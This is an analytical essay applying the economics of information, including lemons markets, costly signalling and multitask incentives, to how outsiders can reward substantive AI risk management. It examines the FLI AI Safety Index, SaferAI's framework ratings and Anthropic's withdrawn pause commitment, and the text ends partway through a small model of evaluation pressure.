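# Rewarding and penalising organisations for how they manage risk when outsiders cannot easily check

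## Why careful risk management is hard to reward

Risk management is the work an organisation does to find out what harm its activities could cause and to make that harm less likely or less severe. A chemical company inspects its valves, a bank caps what one trader can lose, and a frontier developer (a company that trains the most capable general AI models) tests a new model for dangerous abilities before releasing it. Outsiders see little of this work. They mostly see documents such as policies, annual reports and lists of committees. In the case of AI, they also see safety frameworks, in which developers publish what dangers they test for and what they will do if they find them. A careless organisation can produce the same kinds of documents as a careful one, for much less than the work itself would cost.

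Risk management is substantive when it changes what an organisation does about a risk and requires it to give something up. It is cosmetic when it consists of documents, teams or statements that look like risk management but change little. Most organisations probably do some of both, but speaking of substantive and cosmetic organisations is simpler and doesn't change the argument. Outsiders have to recognise substantive work before they can reward it. The economics of information, which grew up around used cars, job applicants and insurance, explains why that is hard and what tends to happen when they fail.

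### Who can reward or penalise, and with what

Many groups can reward or penalise an organisation. Customers can buy elsewhere or write safety terms into their contracts. Skilled recruits can turn down offers, and employees can resign, object internally or talk to a reporter. Investors decide how much capital a company gets and at what price. The press can build or damage its reputation, and peer companies can vouch for it or decline to. Governments have the widest range of options, including purchasing, fines and outright bans. Some of these rewards and penalties are not financial. Arrow (1984) observed in *The Economics of Agency* that economic models of incentives deal almost entirely with payments, although ethical training and reputation do much to keep physicians diligent.

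*AI Governance through Markets* (Tomei, Jain and Franklin, 2025) singles out four financial levers that could influence AI: insurance, auditing, procurement standards and investors' due diligence. One of its success stories is commercial property insurance. When insurers raised premiums on buildings in areas prone to natural disasters, owners made improvements, such as new roofs, that lowered the chance of a claim. But insurers can inspect a roof and estimate from past claims roughly what a good one is worth, and they cannot yet do either for AI. Tomei and colleagues acknowledge that the models are opaque, and that many businesses build on the same few, so one fault could cause losses in several industries at once.

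The people who can reward or penalise a developer also do not bear all of the harm it may cause. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of the evidence by an international group of experts, notes that companies have less reason to invest in safety when harms are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace, and that many of the potential harms fall on people who are neither buyer nor seller. Tomei and colleagues write the risk-adjusted value of an investment as E(X) − λσ(X), where E(X) is the expected return, σ(X) is its variability and λ is the investor's aversion to risk. This calculation leaves out damage to others unless somebody deliberately includes it in the return. Meanwhile, a company that delays a release for more testing may immediately lose customers to a less careful rival. Companies would therefore probably take too little care even if everyone could see exactly what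 each one was doing.

### What outsiders cannot see

Information asymmetry means that an organisation knows more about its risks and conduct than those who judge it. Arrow divided the problems this causes into two kinds. In a hidden-information problem, one party has observed something that the other has not, as when a buyer of life insurance knows more about the chance of an early death than the insurer does. In a hidden-action problem, one party does something that the other cannot watch. Arrow's examples include a patient who cannot tell how diligently the physician is working and a society that cannot fully monitor a polluter.

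A frontier developer presents both problems. Its staff know how a model scored on a test for, say, help with biological weapons, and how hard they tried to draw out that ability. Publishing the score deals with the hidden information, but outsiders still cannot tell whether a low score came from a thorough test or a half-hearted one.

*Towards Publicly Accountable Frontier LLMs* (Anderljung, Smith and colleagues, 2023) treats AI governance as partly an information problem and cites precedents from older industries. For about fifty years, tobacco companies concealed data showing that their products were harmful. Volkswagen designed cars that met emissions standards only while regulators were testing them. The paper adds that an AI developer may have reasons to avoid finding out about risks in the first place. A company that never runs a test has no awkward results to report or conceal. Governments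 are not much better placed than the public to catch this. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025), a Washington think tank, found that technical expertise in advanced AI is concentrated in a handful of companies. It expects voluntary information-sharing with the US government to prove insufficient as the disadvantages of transparency grow.

In most lines of work, people can eventually judge effort they couldn't observe by looking at results. Each result depends partly on effort and partly on luck, but the luck averages out over many results. A surgeon who has performed a thousand operations therefore has a track record. An organisation that guards against a disaster that might happen once in fifty years, or never, has almost no track record, because a careless organisation with ordinary luck would also be expected to get through a year without a disaster.

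Because a disaster is highly informative when it does come, punishing only rare catastrophes, but very harshly, can work in theory, though not in practice. Holmström (2016), in *Pay For Performance and Beyond*, a Nobel lecture on incentive contracts, describes a theoretical example by the economist James Mirrlees. If luck follows a bell curve, an extremely bad result is overwhelming evidence of low effort, and a scheme of very rare, very harsh punishments can come as close as one likes to the ideal contract. Holmström calls the example extremely unrealistic. For catastrophic risks, one reason is that the scheme needs punishments that can grow without limit, but a company can lose no more than everything it has.

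### Unseen quality and the price of the average

When buyers cannot observe quality, sellers of good products lose out. Akerlof (1970), in *The Market for "Lemons"*, explains this using the example of used cars ("lemon" is American slang for a bad car). The seller knows whether a car is a lemon but the buyer does not, so good cars and lemons sell at the same price, which reflects the quality of the average car. Owners of good cars find that price too low and keep their cars, which lowers the average quality of the cars on sale and then their price.

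The process can stop all trade. Suppose that quality runs evenly from 0 to 2, that an owner values a car at its quality, and that a buyer values it at one and a half times its quality. Every car ought to be sold, since buyers value it more than its owner does. But at a price of 1, only owners of cars with quality below 1 will sell. The average car on offer then has a quality of 0.5 and is worth 0.75 to a buyer, who will not pay 1 for it. The same thing happens at any price p up to 2, because the average quality on offer is p/2, which a buyer values at three-quarters of p. Above 2, every owner will sell, but the average car is worth only 1.5 to a buyer. Nobody trades, although at any price up to 3 some owners would sell cars for which buyers would pay that price if they knew the quality.

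Outsiders who cannot tell substantive risk management from cosmetic are like used-car buyers who cannot tell good cars from bad, so they give every organisation roughly the credit that the average one deserves. Akerlof remarked that in such markets, good quality mainly benefits the whole group of sellers whose average it raises, rather than the seller who supplied it. Similarly, a careful AI developer improves the public's opinion of all AI developers, including its careless competitors. The analogy is imperfect because the owner of a good car withdraws it from sale, whereas a developer that gets too little credit for its precautions stays in business and can stop paying for them.

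Akerlof listed institutions that counteract the problem, including guarantees, brand names and licences. A guarantee moves the risk to the seller, which works for a washing machine but less well for a harm too large for the seller to compensate. A brand name lets customers retaliate by not coming back, if they find out that they have reason to. Licensing replaces the buyer's judgement with an examiner's, so its value depends on how good the examiner is. *When Life Gives You AI* (2026) provides a small piece of evidence on this last point, from a user study that simulated a market containing both good AI systems and lemons. It concludes that full disclosure brings users' choices into line with true quality, and that even a simple badge can reduce harmful adoption if the low-accuracy labels reliably flag the lemons. However, accuracy on everyday tasks is much easier to show on a badge than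 the adequacy of precautions against a catastrophe.

### Signals that cost more to fake

A good seller might instead do something that a bad seller would not. Spence (1973), in *Job Market Signaling*, analysed education in this way, deliberately assuming that it teaches nothing of use to an employer. Some workers are worth 1 to the employer and others are worth 2, but the employer cannot tell them apart. Each unit of education costs the less productive worker 1 and the more productive worker ½, in money and effort together. Suppose the employer pays 2 to anyone with at least y* units of education and 1 to everyone else. Reaching y* then raises a worker's wage by 1. It costs the less productive worker y*, so that worker declines if y* is above 1. It costs the more productive worker half of y*, so that worker accepts if y* is below 2. Any requirement between 1 and 2 therefore separates the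 two groups perfectly.

This is the idea of a costly signal, an act that shows seriousness because an organisation that was not serious would find it too expensive. Expense alone is not enough. A lavish safety conference costs a careless company as much as it costs a careful one, so holding one does not help outsiders tell them apart. Spence also described an equilibrium in which everybody buys education because the employer takes its absence as proof of low productivity. If there are equal numbers of both kinds of worker, this can happen with any education requirement below half a unit. Since all the workers meet the requirement, the employer cannot use it to distinguish between them. Published safety documents could end up the same way, with every developer issuing one because not having one would look bad.

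In Spence's signalling model, employers hire people, watch them work, and revise their beliefs if educated workers turn out to be no better than the rest. Outsiders judging catastrophic risk lack this regular feedback. If the event that would correct a mistaken belief comes once in a generation, they can go on rewarding the wrong signal for a long time.

Policy analysts have applied the idea to AI with a slightly different emphasis. *Decoding Intentions*, a 2023 brief from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, defines costly signals as statements or actions that would harm the sender politically, reputationally or financially if it backed down. The brief distinguishes sunk costs, which the sender accepts from the start, from "tying hands", making a public commitment that would be embarrassing to break. Such a commitment is easy to make, so it separates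 serious organisations from others only if somebody notices a breach and the organisation suffers for it. The AI developer Anthropic tested this condition when it withdrew a promise to pause.

### Effort moves to what is measured

Besides finding out whether an organisation is careful or careless, outsiders have to consider how rewards change what people do. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, studied workers with several duties, only some of which an employer can measure. Their opening example is a proposal to pay teachers according to pupils' test scores. Teachers would work harder at the basic skills on the test, and critics feared they would take the time from curiosity, creative thinking and clear expression. In general, the harder a task is to measure, the weaker the rewards should be for any other task that competes with it for the same person's attention.

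The starkest example is Holmstrom and Milgrom's building contractor. A homeowner can measure whether the job finishes on time but not how much attention the contractor pays to detail. The contractor has limited attention and does not mind how it is divided between speed and detail. Any bonus for punctuality, however small, will therefore shift all of it to speed, because a minute spent on detail now earns less. If a job done without attention to detail is worth nothing, the homeowner does best to offer a fixed fee with no bonus. Holmstrom and Milgrom state that this depends on the contractor being willing to do a fair amount of decent work without an incentive. Fixed pay thus suits people who take some pride in the job. It is doubtful that a company under commercial pressure resembles such a person, though its safety staff may.

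The result also reverses if doing either task makes the other easier, because rewarding the measured task then increases the unmeasured one. Writing out a test procedure in full can make it easier to run the test properly, so rewarding good documents need not harm testing. It does harm testing when the people writing the documents would otherwise have been testing, or when management considers the matter closed once the document is released.

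Holmström's lecture gives two business examples. Wells Fargo, a large American bank, measured its branch managers daily on sales of additional products, and as the targets tightened, some of them opened accounts for customers without the customers' knowledge. The sham accounts earned the bank an estimated $2.6 million, but it paid $185 million in penalties and lost a reputation for prudence that had survived the financial crisis. Holmström also thinks that pressure for measurable results on the exploration arm of the oil company BP was probably one of the causes of the Gulf of Mexico spill. Successful exploration is easy to count, while a slight delay in repairing a backup system seems to carry hardly any risk when someone decides to accept it.

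An indirect remedy is to weaken the rewards for whatever competes with the unmeasured task. An employer can do this by cutting the sales bonus, but outsiders who care about safety at an AI company mostly cannot, because the rewards for speed and capability come from customers and investors they do not control.

### A worked example

Economic models of safety often take measurement for granted. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026), which analyses AI supply chains, treats safety abstractly and notes that actual deployment requires metrics and evaluation protocols. The following example, whose figures are invented and describe no real company, shows how much depends on these metrics and protocols.

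Let V be the total value to an organisation of having outsiders believe it serious, counting customers, recruits, capital and lenient regulators together. Let C be the extra cost of substantive risk management over the cosmetic kind. Outsiders credit a substantive organisation with probability q_s and a cosmetic one with probability q_c. The substantive organisation can then expect q_s × V − C, and the cosmetic one q_c × V. Substance pays only if

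(q_s − q_c) × V > C.

Suppose outsiders judge organisations by their published documents, and a cosmetic organisation writes nearly as good a document as a substantive one. If V is $500 million, C is $100 million, q_s is 0.80 and q_c is 0.70, substance returns 0.10 × $500 million, or $50 million, which is half what it costs. An audit is a check by an outside party, with access to non-public information, against a stated claim or standard. If an audit cuts q_c to 0.30 and leaves q_s unchanged, the return on substance rises to $250 million, which exceeds its cost even though the reward is the same size.

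The change is in discriminating power, which is how much more likely a check is to credit an organisation that actually manages risk than one that only appears to. An audit does not automatically have this power. Enron's auditors, whom Anderljung and colleagues cite as a notorious failure, were not independent of the management whose fraud they failed to report.

The observer's side follows from Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence. Suppose that 40% of organisations are serious. After a favourable judgement, the probability that an organisation is serious becomes

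0.40 × q_s ÷ (0.40 × q_s + 0.60 × q_c).

With documents alone, the probability that the organisation is careful is 0.32 ÷ 0.74, or 43%, so reading them all raises the observer's estimate by only three percentage points. With the audit, the probability is 0.32 ÷ 0.50, or 64%. A clean safety record raises the estimate by about as little as the documents do. If a careless organisation has a 2% chance of disaster each year and a careful one 0.5%, ten years without a disaster raise the estimate from 40% to 44%.

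Holmström's ideal incentive contract also depends on how likely the evidence is under high effort compared with low effort. The contract pays a bonus when the evidence is likelier under high effort and imposes a penalty when it is less likely, and both are larger when the evidence is stronger. More evidence is useful only if it adds information about what the agent did. A second policy document adds nothing to the first, however long it is, if an organisation with only cosmetic risk management could have written it just as easily.

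So far we have assumed that outsiders pay the full $500 million after a favourable judgement, even if it barely changes their estimate. Suppose instead that they are more sceptical and pay in proportion to their estimate, so that they pay $500 million only when they are certain. With documents alone, a favourable judgement is then worth about $216 million and an unfavourable one about $154 million, and the return on substance falls from $50 million to roughly $6 million. With the audit, a favourable judgement is worth $320 million and an unfavourable one $80 million, and substance returns $120 million, which still covers its cost. Outsiders are sensible to be sceptical when the check is weak, but their scepticism leaves the careful organisation worse off.

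Honest reporting can make the gap negative. An organisation that tests thoroughly finds more problems than one that does not, and if it publishes them, inattentive outsiders may count them against it. If this lowers q_s to 0.60 while q_c stays at 0.70, the return on substance is minus $50 million, before the cost of testing. Increasing V then increases the penalty for honest reporting.

Larger rewards therefore do little when discriminating power is near zero. With a gap of 0.10, V has to exceed $1 billion before substance pays. With a gap of 0.01 it has to exceed $10 billion, and with no gap no reward is large enough. q_c is also likely to rise as the reward grows, because a cosmetic organisation with billions at stake can afford to improve its imitation. Improving the check is often cheaper. Lowering q_c from 0.70 to 0.55 increases the careful organisation's advantage over a cosmetic one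 by as much as raising the reward from $500 million to $1.25 billion.

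## Public grades in the AI Safety Index

A public grade saves outsiders from reading a company's safety documents themselves. Experts read them and publish a mark, so a job applicant or a legislator can compare companies quickly. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) does this for leading AI developers. The institute is a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks, particularly from AI, and the Summer 2026 edition of its index is the fourth since November 2024. A bad grade does not directly penalise a company, so it matters only if readers act on it. Grades favour substantive risk management over the cosmetic kind only if the graders have evidence that lets them tell the two apart.

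### How the institute arrives at a grade

The index covers nine companies, which the institute chose mainly from a public leaderboard of model performance, with at least one each from North America, Europe and Asia. It grades them on 37 indicators in six domains. Risk Assessment (six indicators) covers the tests a company ran on its best current model. Current Harms (nine) covers how that model behaves and what damage people have linked to the company's products. Safety Frameworks (four) covers the company's published framework, and Existential Safety (four) covers its plans and research for controlling AI that could match or exceed human abilities. Governance and Accountability (four) covers company structure and whistleblowing, and Information Sharing (ten) covers openness, voluntary commitments and lobbying.

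The institute's staff gathered evidence up to 3 June 2026 from company documents, research papers, test results and journalism. They also sent each company a survey about things companies rarely publish, such as how independent their outside testers are. Five of the nine companies answered. The staff then organised the evidence by company and gave it to seven reviewers, including Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, and Robert Trager, who directs an AI governance programme at Oxford.

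Each reviewer graded the domains that matched their expertise, using a written scale of letter grades rather than ranking the companies against each other. In Risk Assessment, for example, a B means robust assessments with limited external review, and an F means no credible assessment. Reviewers decided how much weight to give each indicator within a domain. The institute averaged their grades for each domain and then averaged the six domain grades, so Information Sharing, with ten indicators, counts as much as Safety Frameworks, with four.

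The institute let reviewers choose their own weights so that they could emphasise what they thought most important. It used a fixed scale to hold companies of every size and country to the same expectations, and it keeps most indicators unchanged so that readers can compare editions. It chose indicators on which public evidence shows meaningful differences between companies, so none measures spending on protecting models from theft, which companies rarely disclose. The institute concedes that letting reviewers choose the weights makes grades less consistent and that reviewers' backgrounds affect their judgement. It keeps individual grades confidential, so outsiders cannot see how much the seven reviewers disagreed.

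### The grades and how they moved

| Company | Score | Grade | Grade in Winter 2025 | Answered the survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | C+ | Yes |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C | C+ | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C | C | Yes |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | D | Yes |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | D- | D | Yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | D- | D- | No |
| xAI | 0.65 | F | D | No |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | D | No |
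| Mistral | 0.33 | F | Not graded | No |

The leading three companies did best in Information Sharing, where Anthropic got a B+ and the other two each got a B-. They did worst in Existential Safety, where two got a D+ and one got a D. The other six companies all failed that domain.

Four companies' grades have fallen since Winter 2025 and only Meta's has risen, but the letter grades make some of the changes look larger than they are. A C+ is worth 2.3 points, and the institute appears to round down, so OpenAI missed a C+ by 0.02 points. (One passage of the institute's report still gives it a C+.) OpenAI's drop from C+ to C could therefore mean its score fell by anywhere from 0.02 to about 0.4 points. xAI missed a D- by 0.05 points.

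The grading method also changed slightly. The institute added two indicators to Current Harms, one on serious incidents and one on military use, and Trager joined the panel. The incident indicator probably lowered xAI's grade in that domain, which it failed after reports that people had used its Grok model to make sexualised images of minors. It is reasonable to penalise this, but xAI's conduct may have worsened less between editions than its grade did.

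### Documents, answers and outside tests

By a rough count, 28 of the 37 indicators rest mainly on documents that the companies wrote or signed. The four on incidents, military work, lobbying and the treatment of whistleblowers depend largely on press reports, lawsuits and other public records. Another four are benchmarks that academic and non-profit researchers built and that anyone with access to a model can run. The last indicator records whether the company answered the institute's survey. Survey answers also fill gaps in several of the document-based indicators.

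The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that companies control what they disclose, so it is hard to tell a company that does little about safety from one that does a lot but publishes little of it. The institute cannot verify individual claims and has to assume that official reports are truthful, which it calls a significant limitation given the stakes.

Some documents are harder to fake than others. Anthropic's report on its Claude Opus 4.7 model describes how nine biology experts and two chemistry experts tested whether it would help with weapons, what tools the model had and where it fell short. xAI's report on Grok 4.1 mostly lists benchmark scores. A company that had done no serious testing would struggle to write a report like Anthropic's without inventing results, which its own staff could expose. Reviewers who look for such detail can therefore tell companies apart to some extent,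 and the gap between C+ and D- in Risk Assessment probably reflects a real difference in the work done.

They have much less information for comparing the leaders. One indicator records whether a company commissions independent experts to check the accuracy and quality of its safety evaluations. This check would do the most to reduce the information asymmetry, but the entry for all nine companies is "Not Mentioned". Outsiders do test some models before release, but the developer usually controls what the public learns. OpenAI and Google DeepMind told the institute that they have the final say over what their published reports include about outsiders' findings.

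The outside tests don't depend on trusting a company's account, and they produce a different ranking. Alibaba's model had the highest average on Stanford's HELM Safety benchmark, at 0.98, just above OpenAI's and Anthropic's. On AIR-Bench, which measures how often a model refuses requests it should refuse, Z.ai's model came first with 0.94, compared with 0.86 for Anthropic's. Yet the reviewers failed both Chinese companies in Risk Assessment. Anthropic's model came first on the other two benchmarks, and Meta's had no results on any of the four.

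These findings are compatible because the benchmarks mostly measure how a model responds to bad requests. They give little indication of whether its developer would notice a dangerous new ability or delay a release because of one. The scores also need careful reading. Z.ai's model scored 0.46 on a component of HELM Safety that checks whether a model is both helpful and harmless, which suggests that it refuses some innocent requests too. Google's average of 0.87 on HELM Safety leaves out a score of 0.00 on a test of social bias, where the next lowest score was 0.14. The institute treats benchmark results as a floor because they miss harms such as self-harm linked to chatbots.

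The survey answers show how the index treats companies that admit gaps in their testing. OpenAI disclosed that outside testers finished their work on its GPT-5.5 model only after the model had been widely used inside the company. The institute therefore included assessing the risks of internal use beforehand in its recommendations to OpenAI. The evidence sheets for Anthropic and Google DeepMind give the timing of outside tests as "Not specified", and neither company received a matching recommendation. Z.ai told the institute that it had commissioned no outside testing before release. It got an F in Risk Assessment, the same grade as Alibaba, DeepSeek and Mistral, for which the institute found no public mention of such testing.

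This did not make honesty a losing strategy overall. The institute still ranks OpenAI first in Risk Assessment, partly for the range of its outside testing, and the five companies that answered the survey have the five highest scores. The survey pattern is hard to interpret, though, because careful companies may be more willing to answer, their answers give reviewers more to credit, and companies also get credit simply for answering.

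### Credit for agreeing with the grader

Two of the Information Sharing indicators concern the institute's own projects. One is the survey, and the other is endorsement of the Superintelligence Statement, an October 2025 open letter that the institute organised. The letter calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely.

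The case for counting the survey is fairly good, because a company that answers gives outsiders information they would otherwise lack. Endorsing the statement, however, is a policy position. A developer could manage its risks well and still think a ban unwise, or could sign without changing anything it does. Z.ai's chief executive was the only company leader to sign, and Z.ai has not yet published the safety framework it promised at the 2024 AI summit in Seoul. Signing would be a more meaningful commitment for a company that directed its research towards superintelligence, since going back on it would be embarrassing.

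The two indicators cannot have affected the overall scores much. If reviewers gave all ten indicators in the domain equal weight, these two would make up one-thirtieth of the total, or at most about 0.14 points. That is too little to reorder the top four, but it could easily have decided fifth place, where Z.ai beat Alibaba by 0.01 points.

Some critics have a broader worry about who does the grading. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*, a news report on the index, notes that the institute has long campaigned for aggressive action against catastrophic AI risk and that several of its reviewers share its concerns. This doesn't discredit the grades, since people who worry about a risk are often the ones who study it. But it gives a company with a poor grade an excuse to dismiss it, which would be harder to do if the panel had more varied views.

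Mistral objected for a different reason, telling Axios that the index penalises open models, which customers can download and fit with their own safety controls. The objection has some basis, as one indicator counts against companies that release models without protection against users removing the safeguards. But another indicator, on privacy, favours companies that let customers run models on their own machines. Mistral's model also came last on all four outside benchmarks, so its openness can explain only part of its F grade.

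### A stricter reading of safety frameworks

Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) at SaferAI, a non-profit that studies AI risk management, assessed twelve companies on their safety frameworks alone. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* scores each framework on 65 weighted criteria adapted from practice in industries such as nuclear power and aviation. A criterion earns 0% if the framework does not mention it and 100% if the framework meets it to the highest standard, with five steps in between. The researchers published the quotations and reasoning behind all 780 scores, so a company or a critic can dispute any of them, which is not possible with the confidential grades behind the index.

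The scores range from 8% for Cohere, a smaller developer, to 33% for OpenAI and 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. Stelling and colleagues deliberately set the bar high, at what older industries took decades to develop. But a company that copied the best provision any of the twelve had written for each criterion would score 51%, so much of the shortfall is in things that at least one competitor has already promised. Anthropic's score is for its May 2025 framework, which it replaced in February 2026. SaferAI has a disclosed conflict of interest because it helped the technology company G42 write its framework, which came third with 24%.

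Provisions for checking whether companies follow their frameworks are among the weakest. Seven of the twelve companies (OpenAI, Meta, Amazon, NVIDIA, Magic, Naver and Cohere) score 0% on internal audit, in which staff who are independent of the people managing a risk examine whether the controls work. Microsoft scores highest, at 50%, but its framework doesn't make clear whether the auditors would look at AI risks or only at procedure. Scores for external review are somewhat higher. Anthropic scores 75% for promising a third-party review about once a year, but the review covers only "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes", so a reviewer could confirm that Anthropic followed its steps without judging whether they reduce the risk. None of the twelve promises to let outside evaluators report their findings without interference.

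The scoring depends on wording as much as content, so "we may consider" scores lower than "we will". xAI's draft framework of February 2025 committed the company to having outsiders test its safeguards. The August version says only that xAI "may" give outside testers fuller versions of its publications. Google DeepMind first promised to update its safety arguments after further testing, then changed this to say that it may do so "if deemed necessary". A company cannot break a promise that it may do something, so outsiders have nothing to verify. Stelling and colleagues found such language at the most important points, including decisions to pause development. They accept that some flexibility is sensible while the science is immature, but conclude that current frameworks are better suited to a company's own learning than to accountability to others.

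The study shares the index's main weakness because it also relies on company documents. Stelling and colleagues can measure whether a framework contains a commitment, but not whether the company keeps it or whether the process behind it is any good. They note that xAI released Grok 4 without the report that its framework had led readers to expect. They also found that a company outside the five leading developers had the best score on 24 of the 65 criteria. They suggest that one reason may be that such companies face less pressure to carry out what they write, which makes ambitious commitments less of a burden. If that is right, high scores are easiest to get for companies under the least pressure to keep their commitments, whereas Spence's model requires a useful signal to be harder to send for those who lack the quality it signals.

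### When raters disagree

SaferAI's study and the index both rank Anthropic's and OpenAI's frameworks highest, but they order the next two developers differently. Stelling and colleagues put Meta ahead of Google DeepMind, by 21% to 20%, because Meta makes more explicit commitments about modelling threats and monitoring models after release. The institute's reviewers gave Google DeepMind's framework a C and Meta's a C-. Both gaps are small, and the reviewers had newer evidence. Still, they also used SaferAI's indicators and underlying evidence, and this was not enough to produce the same order.

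Investors have had this problem for years with ratings of companies' environmental, social and governance (ESG) performance. In *Aggregate Confusion*, Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon (2022) compared six major ESG rating agencies and found that ratings of the same firms by different agencies had an average pairwise correlation of only 0.54. They traced 56% of the divergence to agencies measuring the same attribute differently, 38% to covering different attributes and 6% to weighting attributes differently. They also found a rater effect, in which an agency's overall opinion of a firm influences its marks in particular categories.

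If AI ratings behave similarly, agreeing on how to measure each indicator would improve consistency more than fixing the weights in the index. The rater effect could also arise when a reviewer who already has a view of a company grades it in several domains. Disagreement between raters weakens the incentive to improve, because a company can advertise its most favourable rating, and improvements that satisfy one rater may get no credit from another.

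### Whether grades change conduct

The best reason to think that grades can work is a study of an older kind of rating. In *How Firms Respond to Being Rated*, Chatterji and Toffel (2010) studied several hundred firms that a social rating agency had assessed for investors. Firms with poor environmental ratings later improved their environmental performance more than other firms did. The effect was concentrated in firms that could improve cheaply and in those that stood to gain more from improving, such as firms in highly regulated industries.

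Chatterji and Toffel could judge improvement by toxic emissions, which American facilities have to report to the government. A firm that only improved its publicity would not have counted as improving. AI safety has no comparable measure, so a company's response to a poor grade appears mainly in the same kinds of documents the grade was based on.

The finding about easy improvements is therefore less reassuring for AI. The Future of Life Institute's web page for the index lists ways for each company to raise its future scores "with relatively modest effort". Some would be hard, such as restoring the pledges to pause development that four of the leading companies have weakened. Others ask a company to publish a framework or a whistleblowing policy. Publishing is worthwhile because it gives employees and regulators something to hold the company to, but it is also the easiest improvement for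 an organisation whose risk management is only cosmetic.

There is much less direct evidence that an AI company has changed a practice because of a grade. Max Tegmark, who chairs the institute, told Axios that the survey is "already having an impact in internal discussions". He also pointed out that more than half the companies now take part, when at first there was little or no interest. But he has an interest in the index's success, and Axios reports no example of a practice that changed. xAI, which had answered the survey in earlier editions, did not answer this time.

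Meta rose from sixth place to fourth in the index. Its updated framework covers more risks, and it has run more internal and external evaluations. Any of three developments besides the index could have produced this improvement. Meta reorganised its AI leadership in 2025, and the institute's reviewers noticed a change of attitude afterwards. Legal deadlines were approaching in the United States and the European Union. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI also updated their frameworks in the same period.

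## Anthropic's promise to pause and its withdrawal

Grades describe what a company has already written or done, but outsiders can also look at what it has promised. If a company would be harmed by breaking a promise, making that promise is some evidence that it means it. Anthropic made the best-known promise of this kind in September 2023, when it said in its Responsible Scaling Policy that it would stop developing more capable models if it did not have the right safeguards ready. It withdrew that promise on 24 February 2026. The person who led the revision has described the promise's good and bad effects inside the company, and Anthropic has since published enough for outsiders to start judging what replaced it.

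### What Anthropic promised

The policy tied precautions to capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability at which a safety framework calls for stronger safeguards. One example is the ability to help someone with ordinary scientific training make a biological weapon. Anthropic would test its models as they improved, and it had to have the matching set of safeguards, called an AI Safety Level (ASL), in place before a model reached a threshold. If the safeguards were not ready, it would pause development and deployment. In version 2.2 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), Anthropic still called the 2023 policy "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards.

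The scheme had its clearest effect in May 2025, when Anthropic activated the third level, ASL-3. The company felt it could no longer argue convincingly that the risk of its models helping novices make such weapons was low. The ASL-3 protections include measures against theft of the trained model and classifiers, separate AI systems that screen conversations and block dangerous ones. In the same month, according to Anthropic's version log, the company amended a footnote so that the ASL-3 security standard no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders.

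Anthropic's promise to pause always had exceptions, which Williams and Freund trace in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organisation GovAI. The 2023 version of the policy let Anthropic loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless rival was about to cause a global catastrophe. A footnote in the more permissive second version let Anthropic lower its safeguards if another developer was about to cross a threshold without equivalent safeguards, though Anthropic would then press the US government to act. Anthropic could also revise the whole policy whenever it chose. Eleven other companies later adopted similar frameworks, and legislators in California, New York and the European Union built on them.

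### How the promise changed work inside the company

Holden Karnofsky helped to invent this kind of policy in 2023, working with METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. He began advising Anthropic about a year after it adopted its policy, joined full-time in January 2025 and started pushing for the revision the next month. He is married to Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, whose brother Dario is its chief executive. He has inside knowledge of the policy and strong personal reasons to want the company to do well. The parts of his account that are awkward for Anthropic therefore deserve more weight.

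In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), a post he published on the day of the change, Karnofsky writes that the promise worked mainly through fear of embarrassment. Anthropic had publicly said what it thought safe development required, and people worked hard to avoid falling short because it would have looked bad. This did not depend on anyone believing the promise was unbreakable.

Karnofsky's main example is resistance to jailbreaks, which are prompts that get round a model's safeguards. Researchers gave priority to better classifiers largely because of the policy. Engineers had to fit the classifiers into the product and keep them cheap to run. Other staff had to deal with customers whose innocent requests were blocked, decide who should be exempt, and make sure that partner companies offering the models ran the same checks. These people had different managers and different views of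 what was dangerous. He thinks that without a public goal only some of them would have made the work a priority, and the protection would have been weak.

Anthropic also published a report on its ASL-3 safeguards, which mattered because employees expected to have to account for departures from it. When someone later proposed weakening a safeguard, colleagues often pointed out that they would have to explain the change in the next update. This was substantive risk management, and it took effort and tried customers' patience.

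Karnofsky is not sure that the result justified the effort. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong and replied to Karnofsky there, doubts that it achieved much. He believes that jailbreaking any current model takes about ten hours of work, a small part of the time a serious weapons project would take. He says he has spent only about five hours thinking about the matter. Karnofsky calls the record on security mixed. The policy led Anthropic to concentrate on preventing theft of its models, and he worries that the company neglected many ordinary security improvements as a result.

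### Pressure on the people who make the finding

The next thresholds concerned models that could substantially help a state's weapons programme or dramatically accelerate AI research. Staff generally understood that crossing them would require protection against state-backed hackers. Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance of reaching these thresholds within two years. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to have that protection by then without a pause that might last years or restrictions almost as severe.

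A goal this remote did little to guide anyone's work, but it affected how staff assessed the models. If they declared that a model had crossed one of these thresholds, the policy would require Anthropic to pause or slow down, which Karnofsky thought would badly damage the company for little public benefit. He felt "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems to lack relevant capabilities". He does not think Anthropic made any unreasonable judgements, but he wanted to remove the pressure.

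This problem arises whenever an organisation is responsible for making a finding that would automatically bring it a heavy penalty. Staff who report that a threshold has been crossed bring the penalty on themselves and their colleagues at once, but they suffer for missing a crossing only if somebody later shows that they were wrong.

A small model shows how strong the pressure can be. Let p be the probability, in the staff's honest opinion, that a model has crossed the threshold. Reporting a crossing costs the company K, the price of a pause. Staying silent about a real crossing costs it M if somebody exposes it, which happens with probability d. A company that considers only its own costs will report a crossing when

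p > K ÷ (d × M).

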